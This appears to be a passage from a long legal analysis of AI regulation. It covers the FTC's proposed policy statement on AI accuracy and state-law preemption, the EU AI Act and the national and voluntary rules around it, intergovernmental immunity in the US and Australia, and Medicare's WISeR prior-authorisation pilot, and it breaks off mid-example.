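4. A state law that requires a company to deceive consumers conflicts with Section 5, so Section 5 preempts it.

The FTC's example of improper steering is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The agency does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. A company can also avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model aims for, but disclosure in the terms of service is not enough (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026)).

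**What consumers expect.** The FTC took its evidence about companies' promises largely from their marketing. In joint comments, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) reply that companies promise different things in their advertisements. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and unfiltered, while Anthropic describes Claude as safe, accurate and secure. The groups also note that the FTC cited no consumer survey or complaint data, although it requires advertisers to have evidence for their own claims.

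Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, makes a similar criticism in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He classes slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The FTC also cited a statistic that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed points out that people could do this and still expect a system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

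The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state civil rights law, and don't expect AI systems to discriminate. It says the FTC left these expectations out. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. But people can support such a requirement because they doubt that companies already behave this way. A chatbot user in Texas also has no particular reason to expect Colorado's law to affect the answers.

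The FTC's best reply is that it could sue a single company over specific promises and survey that company's customers, so it does not need one expectation for a whole industry. This would make the premise much easier to defend, but the premise would no longer support a general conclusion about state AI laws.

The commenters disagree less about deceptive steering than their tone suggests. Sayyed agrees with the FTC that a company's motive doesn't matter if it misleads consumers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company advertises one thing and secretly designs its product to do another.

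The groups object to using "accuracy" as the test. Officials can check a medical classifier against known diagnoses, and can check individual facts in a chatbot's answer. But they can't compare the chatbot as a whole with an unaltered version, because developers have to choose how a model should behave before it is useful. If the FTC decided which choices were ideological, the groups argue, it would be judging lawful speech by its viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment. Sayyed also finds the proposal uneven because it treats undisclosed efforts to promote equity as suspect but exempts some undisclosed refusals made on safety grounds, although both can keep users from getting what they asked for.

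The most favourable reading of the proposal is narrow. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* argues that the proposal's legal analysis applies only to companies' claims about their models, not to the models' outputs. That reading considerably weakens the speech objection, but it weakens the threat to state law as well, because a company could satisfy the FTC by correcting its marketing without changing its model.

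EPIC also argues that algorithmic discrimination is probably itself an unfair practice under Section 5. It cites the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had failed to test the accuracy of its facial recognition system. If EPIC is right, a company that ignored a state anti-discrimination law might increase its legal risk under federal law. The argument is a fair warning to companies, but it does not refute the FTC's premise, because unfairness and deception are separate violations. A lender could remove an unfair bias from its model and still lie to customers about how the model works.

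The claim that Colorado requires deception is the weakest part of the FTC's argument. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the Colorado rules at the centre of the proposal had already been repealed, but the FTC said their replacement raised similar concerns because a developer could be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product.

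Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF answer that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. The replacement act calls for documentation and notices, which give people more information. Its liability provision applies to discrimination that is already illegal, and only to uses the developer intended or promoted.

The FTC could reply that liability changes behaviour even when a statute doesn't prescribe a particular output. Suppose an employer uses a hiring model exactly as its developer advertised, and the model unlawfully screens out older applicants. The developer may share the fault, so it has a reason to adjust the model's scores in advance. This is plausible, but the preemption premise concerns laws that *require* deception. An incentive to adjust a model isn't such a requirement, and the act, as the commenters describe it, doesn't require a developer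 to hide the adjustment.

The option to disclose also makes it hard to show that a company could not obey both laws. Sayyed argues that a company can change its system to meet Colorado's requirements and tell users that it has done so. The FTC itself says that adequate disclosure prevents deception. As in *Wyeth*, the company can comply with both laws.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the FTC's disclosure route is unconstitutional because it would force companies to announce that they had put ideology ahead of accuracy. If they are right, disclosure might seem a poor way to resolve the conflict. Sayyed responds by distinguishing what the FTC may demand from what a company may choose to say. A company can comply with both laws by describing its objectives factually and in its own words.

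The FTC can still make the obstruction argument that succeeded in *Geier*. Arnold & Porter suggest it might argue that state laws press developers to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully or to administer consistently, which undermines Section 5's purpose of preventing deception. This is the FTC's best reply because it does not require showing that companies cannot comply with both laws. Sayyed rejects it, arguing that a burden on disclosure is not enough. *Geier* also involved a regulation that set out a specific federal plan, whereas Section 5 is a general ban on deception with no plan for how AI models should behave. A court could accept the FTC's argument in an extreme case, such as a state law that forbade companies to reveal how they had altered a model. Colorado's law is a poor candidate because it requires companies to document and notify.

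### The statute and the policy statement

The claim that "the FTC preempts state AI laws" could mean that Section 5 displaces a state law or that the FTC's policy statement does. These two claims need separate answers, but people often treat them as one in public debate.

Section 5 is a federal statute, so it can displace a state law that conflicts with it. But it has no clause overriding state law and doesn't occupy the field of consumer protection, where every state has its own laws. The *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) from TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, cites the long-established rule that state laws on deceptive practices are valid unless they and the federal law can't stand together. A company would have to identify a particular state duty and persuade a court that the duty conflicts with Section 5 in this way. If it succeeded, Section 5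 would displace the duty whether or not the FTC had published a statement on the matter.

The FTC's policy statement can't displace state law. Federal law distinguishes the FTC's general statements of policy from its rules that define specific practices as unlawful, and only those rules create duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. EPIC argues on constitutional grounds that Congress makes federal law, and that the FTC can't use a statement to obtain a result Congress has declined to enact.

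Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point to a close precedent. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement on open access to the internet but said it was not adopting rules. Three years later it tried to enforce the statement's principles against Comcast, an internet provider that had interfered with file-sharing traffic. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the agency had not tied the order to a responsibility Congress had given it. A policy statement that could not support an order against one company could hardly invalidate the laws of several states.

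The FTC's defenders can fairly answer that its wording is more careful than its critics imply. The proposal describes state law as preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, which describes existing doctrine. The agency may explain how it reads Section 5, bring a case on that reading and ask a judge to agree. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept this, and they agree with the FTC that compliance with state law is no defence to breaking federal law. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), a judge must interpret Section 5 independently, and *Wyeth* gives little reason to defer to the agency on preemption.

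The critics disagree about whether a formal rule would help. Sayyed thinks that to create binding duties, the FTC would have to use the demanding rulemaking procedure Congress set for it, which includes hearings and judicial review. The three advocacy groups argue that even a properly made rule would fail, because Congress never gave the FTC power to set national standards for AI outputs or to override state AI laws. They rely on the major-questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. They also point out that the executive order included a separate request for legislation from Congress, which would have been unnecessary if a policy statement were enough.

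The FTC does not appear to have finalised its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, labels it a "proposed policy statement" and gives no effective date. The FTC (2026) announced a 2–0 vote to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. Adoption would clarify the FTC's intentions but would not change the statement's legal force.

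The proposal may still influence companies. An FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that eventually wins, and EPIC worries that the threat of one will discourage companies from following state laws. A developer that disregarded Colorado's new act for this reason would be taking a considerable risk. Once the standstill ends, the attorney general can enforce the act unless a court has blocked it, and an FTC policy statement would not be a defence.

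## How far the EU's binding law leaves room for national and voluntary rules

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and prevails over conflicting national law. Member states can make their own AI rules, but mainly on matters that the Act doesn't cover or expressly leaves to them. The Act also relies on voluntary codes and standards. Its duties start on different dates. Some of its rules on policing do not bind Denmark or, in many cases, Ireland.

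### What member states can no longer regulate

Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU replace differing national rules that obstruct its single market. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, EU legislators wanted to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that existing law did not sufficiently cover, and they feared that member states would each write their own AI rules. Under recital 1, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it.

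The EU's AI Act limits national rules most clearly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires their developers to manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, and member states may not demand more on these matters. France, for example, could not require a developer to obtain a French accuracy certificate before selling such software there.

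Member states' powers are less clear over systems on which the Act imposes no duties, such as most spam filters and music recommenders. Read literally, recital 1 bars national restrictions on these too, and a national ban would fragment the market. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force of its own. A member state could therefore argue that the Act's articles do not address spam filters and so leave them to national law. The argument from recital 1 seems stronger against a rule aimed at AI products as such, while the member state's argument is stronger for a general law, such as one on consumer contracts, that happens to affect companies using AI.

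Article 114 also lets a member state introduce a new rule stricter than a harmonised one, but only under narrow conditions. The state must point to new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and to a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU adopted the harmonised rule. It must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which normally has six months to approve or reject the new rule.

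### Where the Act lets member states decide

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether a public or a private body carries out the activity (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A contractor that builds a target-recognition model for the Polish army is therefore subject to Polish law. If the police later use the same model to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use.

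Other EU law may still apply to a system excluded from the AI Act. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, cites Court of Justice rulings that limit the similar exclusion in data protection law to processing by purely governmental authorities. If an intelligence agency obtains its data from an internet provider, EU law can govern the provider's role in supplying it, even though the AI Act doesn't cover the agency's model.

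Article 2(11) of the EU's AI Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and it permits collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. Spain, for instance, could forbid employers to dismiss anyone solely because of an AI score. The provision remains in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Here the Act sets a minimum, but only for workers' rights against employers, so Article 2(11) would be a weak basis for a Spanish rule on how developers anywhere must train their models.

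**Police biometrics.** Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or safety
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a serious crime that appears in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

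Even for these purposes, the police need a national law that permits the use. Article 5(5) lets each member state decide whether to pass one, and allows stricter limits than the Act's. If a member state passes no such law, the ban stays fully in place. For searches of recorded footage, the European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its online guide to the Act, says that member states may also pass more restrictive laws.

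Member states also designate their own supervisory authorities under Article 70 and lay down penalties under Article 99, within limits that the Act sets.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act impose duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models. All providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, and most must also document their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These articles are binding, but they leave some details open, such as how thorough an evaluation must be.

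The code of practice supplies detail that the articles lack. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider may sign the code and use its adherence as evidence of compliance. The law firm Paul Weiss says the code creates no legally binding obligations and is meant only to help providers meet duties they already have.

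Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The September 2026 list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, but this doesn't show that they refused to sign.

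Meta and Microsoft have the same duties but prove compliance differently. Microsoft can document a model on the code's standard form. Meta must persuade the European Commission that documents of its own design satisfy Article 53, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other providers. Article 101 adds another incentive to sign, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

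A signatory that breaks the EU code doesn't automatically break the law. If it skipped an evaluation it had promised, the Commission would probably look closely at it, but would still have to show that the omission violated Article 55. In California, a large developer violates the statute if it fails to follow its own published framework.

In July 2026 the EU also gave up a way of making such codes more than voluntary. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Under the amended version, the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Commission may still impose binding common rules if it finds a code on labelling AI-generated content inadequate.

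### Codes of conduct and harmonised standards

Article 95 encourages a much weaker instrument, the code of conduct, which lets developers of lower-risk systems volunteer to follow some or all of the high-risk requirements. For example, the maker of a music recommender might promise to keep technical documentation and test for bias. The Act sets no penalty for breaking such a promise, and a developer who keeps it gets no presumption of conformity.

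Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have much more legal effect. Under Article 40, once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a high-risk system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). If a standard covered accuracy and logging but not human oversight, the developer would still have to prove separately that its oversight measures were adequate.

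The presumption is rebuttable. A national authority can investigate a system it suspects of non-compliance, and Article 82 lets it demand corrective action even from a compliant system that endangers people. But the developer is still in a much better position than a competitor that invented its own method. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of these legal effects, even though private bodies write it and nobody has to follow it.

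A company that declines to use a standard can also lose its choice of procedure. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), signed in July, carries this over to high-risk AI in those products. The manufacturer can still do its own assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, covering all the Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

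The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to develop AI standards. They missed the August 2025 deadline, and the work was still under way in April 2026. The Commission called standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty" and warned that their absence endangered the start of the high-risk rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU responded by postponing the binding rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, or formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its preamble blames the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The main dates are now:

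| Rule | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5's original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
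| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities already on the market when the duties start | 2 August 2030 |

A high-risk system that a developer sold before the relevant date does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The developer can keep selling more units of the same model without new certification. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

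The Omnibus both loosened and tightened the Act. Providers and deployers must now support AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Omnibus also added the ban on "nudification" systems, which took effect this week. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as those that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

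The Omnibus also moved some enforcement to the upper tier. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for supervising the provider when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and still supervise most other organisations that use these systems. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

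### Whether Italy's law adds duties

Until December 2027, a company using AI to screen job applicants in the EU has few duties under the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, as do national laws on employment and discrimination. Italy has also passed a general AI statute, Law 132/2025, which has been in force since 10 October 2025.

Article 3(5) of Italy's AI law disclaims any new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. For developers, the law largely repeats the Act, but several other articles impose duties on people who use AI in their work. These duties vary in how much they add to the Act.

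Article 11 adds little to employers' existing duties. It requires them to tell workers about AI in the cases covered by a 1997 decree, which Italy had already amended to cover fully automated systems used in hiring, managing or monitoring staff. Article 26(7) of the AI Act contains a comparable duty for high-risk systems in the workplace, but it does not apply until December 2027. An Italian warehouse that lets software assign shifts without human involvement must already inform its workers, mainly because of the older Italian law. Article 2(11) of the AI Act permits this national requirement.

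Article 13 of Italy's AI law sets rules for lawyers, accountants and other professionals that have no equivalent in the EU's AI Act. They may use AI only for supporting tasks, their own intellectual work must predominate, and they must tell clients in clear language which AI systems they use. A lawyer who asked a chatbot to draft a contract and sent it on after a quick glance would probably break the Italian rule without breaking the Act. The Italian law sets no fine for this, so enforcement would probably depend on professional discipline or a client's claim.

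It is unclear whether Italy may limit professionals to using AI for supporting tasks. A critic could invoke recital 1, because the limit restricts the use of AI and nothing in the Act explicitly authorises it. Italy can reply that it is regulating what professionals owe their clients, which the Act does not harmonise. Recital 63 helps Italy somewhat, because under it the use of a high-risk system may still be unlawful under national law compatible with EU law. The duty to inform clients seems fairly safe on this reasoning. The limit to supporting tasks is more vulnerable, since it could keep a professional from using a system for a purpose that the Act lets developers sell it for.

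Other provisions go beyond the Act. Article 15 reserves decisions on the law, the facts and the evidence to human judges, whereas the Act permits AI that helps judges with such work but classes it as high-risk. Article 4 requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. This could affect companies that offer chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of no new obligations for AI systems. Article 26 makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-generated images or recordings of them without consent. The Omnibus bans nudification systems and expressly allows criminal prosecutions of this kind as well.

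National provisions that overlap with the Act still matter because they can apply earlier. Suppose an Italian town bought software in 2026 that helps officials decide who receives social benefits. This is a high-risk use, but if the software's design does not change, the Act's high-risk duties may not apply to it until August 2030. Article 14 of the Italian law already requires the town to let people know how its AI works, keep its use traceable and leave the decision to an official. Article 14 may be the only binding rule written specifically for this kind of AI for up to four years.

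Italy's freedom to set its own rules in the meantime has limits. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), the Court of Justice held that member states waiting to implement a directive may not adopt measures that would seriously compromise its result. The same reasoning probably applies to a regulation whose duties have not yet started, so Italy could hardly use the delay to set up a national licensing scheme for hiring software that it would have to dismantle in December 2027.

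### One police system in Denmark and Sweden

Some of the AI Act's police rules do not bind all member states equally. These rules rest on Article 16 TFEU, which concerns data protection, and Denmark and Ireland have treaty protocols that limit how far such rules bind them in police and criminal matters.

The European Commission's *Recital 41* sets out that, under Protocol 22, Denmark is not bound by certain rules in police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters. These are the bans on predicting crime from personality or profiling alone and on sorting people by sensitive traits from their biometric data, the limits on live biometric identification in Article 5(1)(h) and Article 5(2) to (6), and the rules on searching recorded footage in Article 26(10).

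In a hypothetical case, police in Copenhagen, Denmark, and Malmö, Sweden, buy the same system from the same developer to compare faces at railway stations with a police watchlist. The two forces want to find a man suspected of burgling several homes in both countries.

The Act forbids the Malmö police to use the system live for this search. Burglary is not listed in Annex II, so no Swedish law could authorise the search, however long the sentence for the crime. The ban does not apply in Copenhagen, where other law determines whether the police may search.

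If the man were instead suspected of murder, which Annex II lists, the Malmö police could search for him, provided that Swedish law allowed live identification. They would have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system in an EU database and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they could start without approval and request it within 24 hours. If the court refused, they would have to stop at once and delete the data and results. In Copenhagen, the Act would require none of these steps specific to live identification.

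Other laws still limit what the Danish police can do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the Act does not prohibit may still be unlawful under other laws. Denmark has chosen to implement the EU's data protection directive for police, which allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary. It is also a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the Convention when police used facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester on the Moscow metro. A Danish court would probably give the police more latitude in a burglary investigation, but it would still ask whether scanning thousands of travellers was proportionate.

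The mismatch is different for recorded footage. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems. Until then, neither force has to follow Article 26(10). From then on, the Malmö police will generally need approval to search station recordings for a suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours of starting, and will have to report each year on their use of such systems. The Copenhagen police won't have these duties unless Denmark adopts similar ones itself.

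Denmark's exception does little to help the developer because it does not cover the requirements for the product itself, such as accuracy, logging and human oversight, which are based on Article 114. From December 2027 the developer must meet the same design requirements for both customers. It could sell them one product, but it would make sense for the Malmö version to block live searches until an officer enters an approval or declares an emergency. Copenhagen could choose to turn that feature on.

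A joint operation would be harder to judge. The Act defines a deployer as the body under whose authority a system is used. If Swedish police sent their burglary watchlist to Copenhagen and received live alerts from Danish cameras, a court could well decide that they shared that authority, though they might argue that only the Danish police had used the system. The argument for a violation would be much weaker if the Danish police ran their own search and later told police in Malmö about a match. Separate rules, including the EU's Prüm II regulation, govern the exchange of police data.

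Ireland's position is more conditional. The European Commission's *Recital 40* lists essentially the same provisions but exempts Ireland only where it is also not bound by the underlying EU rules on police or judicial cooperation. According to the law firm William Fry, Ireland can opt into such measures case by case. If it joins one that requires compliance with EU data protection rules, the AI Act's corresponding limits can bind Irish police for that activity. Police could therefore need the approval the Act requires for one search but not for another, even when using the same system.

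## Whether one government's rule binds another government

The EU's AI Act binds the police in Malmö much as it binds a private company. In a federation, a law may cover every private user of an AI system but not an agency of the other tier that uses the same system. This problem differs from displacement, which concerns which of two governments' laws governs the same person. Courts in the United States and Australia have separate doctrines on when one government is subject to the other's law.

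### State laws and US federal agencies

American states generally can't regulate the federal government. Lawyers call this intergovernmental immunity and trace it to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Maryland had taxed the Bank of the United States, which Congress had created, but imposed no comparable tax on other banks. The Supreme Court struck the tax down, reasoning that states may not burden or control federal operations.

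Courts once read the federal government's immunity from state law so broadly that a state law could fail just because it raised federal costs. The doctrine is now narrower, as the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Washington* (2022). A state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or its contractors, but a neutral law may raise their costs. Washington State had made it easier for workers cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, but in practice the change covered only those who worked for federal contractors. The federal government, which paid those claims, estimated that $17 million to $37 million was at stake. The Court unanimously held the law unconstitutional because state and private employers did not bear the same cost. Congress can waive the immunity, but only in clear terms.

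Suppose California required every employer that screens job applicants with AI to audit the software. The law would not bind a federal agency hiring staff in Los Angeles, but it would probably bind a private company that runs a call centre for the agency. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *Within Bounds* that contractors rarely share the government's status, so neutral state laws usually apply to them. In 2025, for example, a federal appeals court applied Washington's minimum wage law to detainees working in a privately run immigration facility. Justia's *Federal Instrumentalities and Personnel and State Police Power* more cautiously describes states' power to regulate federal contractors as less clearly established than their power to tax them.

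A state can also exceed its authority with a law that doesn't mention the federal government. Appeals courts struck down California's ban on private immigration detention and a similar New Jersey law because they would have removed a whole category of contractor that federal authorities relied on. Rubenstein thinks Congress, rather than the courts, should deal with such burdens.

A contractor may also have a defence if the government authorised the conduct it is being sued over. But Manfredi (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, reports that the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in February that this is a defence to liability and doesn't exempt the contractor from trial. A contractor that loses the argument early must therefore wait for a final judgment before it can appeal.

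### Federal orders to US states

Congress can regulate private people and companies, but the anti-commandeering rule bars it from ordering a state to legislate or to enforce a federal programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* describes how the Court applied the rule in *Printz v. United States* (1997) to a federal law that made state and local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

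In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court extended the rule to prohibitions, in a case about a federal statute that forbade states to authorise sports betting. According to Justia's summary of the decision, the ban didn't count as preemption either, because it gave an order to state legislatures rather than regulating private actors.

The wording of a federal AI statute would therefore matter a great deal. Congress could set duties for developers and protect them from additional state duties, but it could not order Colorado's legislature to repeal the state's AI act or Colorado's attorney general to enforce a federal one.

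State agencies still have to obey many federal laws. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld federal limits on states' disclosure of driver licence records. The statute regulated states as owners of databases, alongside private resellers of the data, and didn't require states to regulate their own residents. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably require everyone who runs face-matching software, including state licensing departments, to test it.

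A state may also keep its own agencies out of federal work. Rubenstein cites a 2022 decision that upheld an Illinois law barring counties from detaining people for federal immigration authorities. Illinois could likewise bar state agencies from running a federal matching model, unless the state had agreed to run it.

### The Commonwealth and the states in Australia

Australia's High Court limited the Commonwealth's power over the states in *Melbourne Corporation v Commonwealth* (1947). A federal statute barred private banks from serving states and local councils without the federal Treasurer's consent, which would have pushed their accounts towards the Commonwealth's own bank. The Court held the provision invalid. The Commonwealth may not use its powers to place a special burden on the states or to impair their ability to function as governments.

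This leaves the Commonwealth considerable room to bind the states. In *Re Australian Education Union* (1995), the Court accepted that a federal tribunal could set minimum wages for most state employees, but not decide how many people a state employed. The AI law planned for 2027 could therefore probably require public hospitals to report serious AI incidents on the same terms as private ones. A federal ban on using AI to advise state cabinets would be much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

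Parliament also has to choose to bind the states. In the Privacy Act it mostly chose not to, so the Sydney insurer's new disclosure duty does not apply to a public hospital in the same city. New South Wales privacy law covers the hospital instead.

State laws have a more limited effect on the Commonwealth. In *Commonwealth v Cigamatic* (1962), New South Wales company law would have ended the Commonwealth's traditional right to be paid before other creditors when a company failed. The High Court held that a state could not take that right away.

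The decision seemed to give the Commonwealth a wide immunity until 1997, when the High Court held in *Henderson's Case* that state tenancy law bound the Defence Housing Authority, a Commonwealth body. The authority was renting a house from Mr Henderson, who had asked a New South Wales tribunal to let him in to inspect it. A state can't change the Commonwealth's legal capacities, but it can regulate how the Commonwealth carries out an ordinary transaction.

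It can be hard to distinguish a Commonwealth capacity from the way the Commonwealth uses it. If New South Wales required all landlords who screen applicants with AI to give reasons for refusals, the law would probably bind a Commonwealth body that rented out homes, provided the law was meant to cover governments. A state law forbidding the federal benefits agency to use AI to assess pensions would almost certainly fail.

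### EU institutions under the AI Act

The EU has no anti-commandeering rule, and its laws routinely order member states to act. Under the AI Act, national agencies have duties as deployers, but Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined. If public hospitals in two member states broke the same rule, only one might be fined.

The Act also covers the EU's own institutions and agencies when they develop or use AI. Under Article 74, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that already enforces privacy law against them, supervises all of them except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. Article 100 allows fines of up to €1.5 million for prohibited uses of AI and €750,000 for other violations, whereas a company can be fined €35 million or more for a prohibited use.

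These fines probably deter little, since the money returns to the EU budget. The Supervisor's orders could matter more. In March 2024 the Supervisor found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules and ordered the Commission to fix this, so it has some record of acting against a powerful institution.

National AI laws have much less legal force over EU bodies. Italy's law requires the country's public administrations to tell people how their AI works, but the European Food Safety Authority, an EU agency in Parma, is not one of those administrations. An EU protocol on privileges and immunities would give the agency a further defence if Italy tried to include it.

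### The federal clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. A country that ratifies this treaty must apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private companies, the country can apply the treaty's principles or take other appropriate measures.

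Article 33 lets a federation ratify the convention with a reservation that limits its obligations to those consistent with its constitutional division of powers. The convention must still apply to the central government. If a provision concerns matters that belong to constituent states with no constitutional duty to legislate, the central government must send those states the provision with its "favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. The same text can therefore be binding for the central government and merely a recommendation for the states, but only if the federation makes this reservation. Article 34 permits no other kind of reservation.

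Canada, a federation, signed the convention in February 2025, but signing alone doesn't bind it to the convention's duties. If Canada ratified with the reservation, its federal immigration department would have to assess the risks of an AI system that sorts visa applications. A provincial hospital in Ontario would have no such duty under the convention, and the federal government would only have to recommend that the province adopt one.

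### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many of them choose private Medicare Advantage plans. The rest have traditional Medicare, in which the federal government pays doctors' claims itself. It has seldom required prior authorisation, which is the payer's approval of a treatment in advance.

On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen services and tests whether technology companies can reduce fraud and low-value care. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) sets out the pilot.

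A doctor sends a request and the patient's records to the company, directly or through Medicare's regional claims contractor. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets the company use AI to approve requests but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If a doctor skips the request, the claim goes through a review before Medicare pays, and a denied claim can go through Medicare's usual appeals process.

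The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality, which gives them an obvious reason to refuse coverage. One restraint is that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

Section 4201.156 of the Texas *Insurance Code* forbids companies that review treatment for insurers from using an automated decision system to make, "wholly or partly", a denial on medical grounds. The definition of such a system includes algorithms that only suggest or recommend a decision. The ban covers health plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026, the day WISeR began. But the same chapter exempts federal contracts to review care for people eligible for Medicare. That exemption is at least two decades old, so legislators did not write it with AI in mind.

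Suppose two patients in Houston need the same steroid injection for back pain. One is 70 and has traditional Medicare. The other is 45 and bought a Texas-regulated insurance policy, which renewed in January. The same company reviews both requests with the same software, which recommends refusing both because the records don't show that either patient tried other treatment first.

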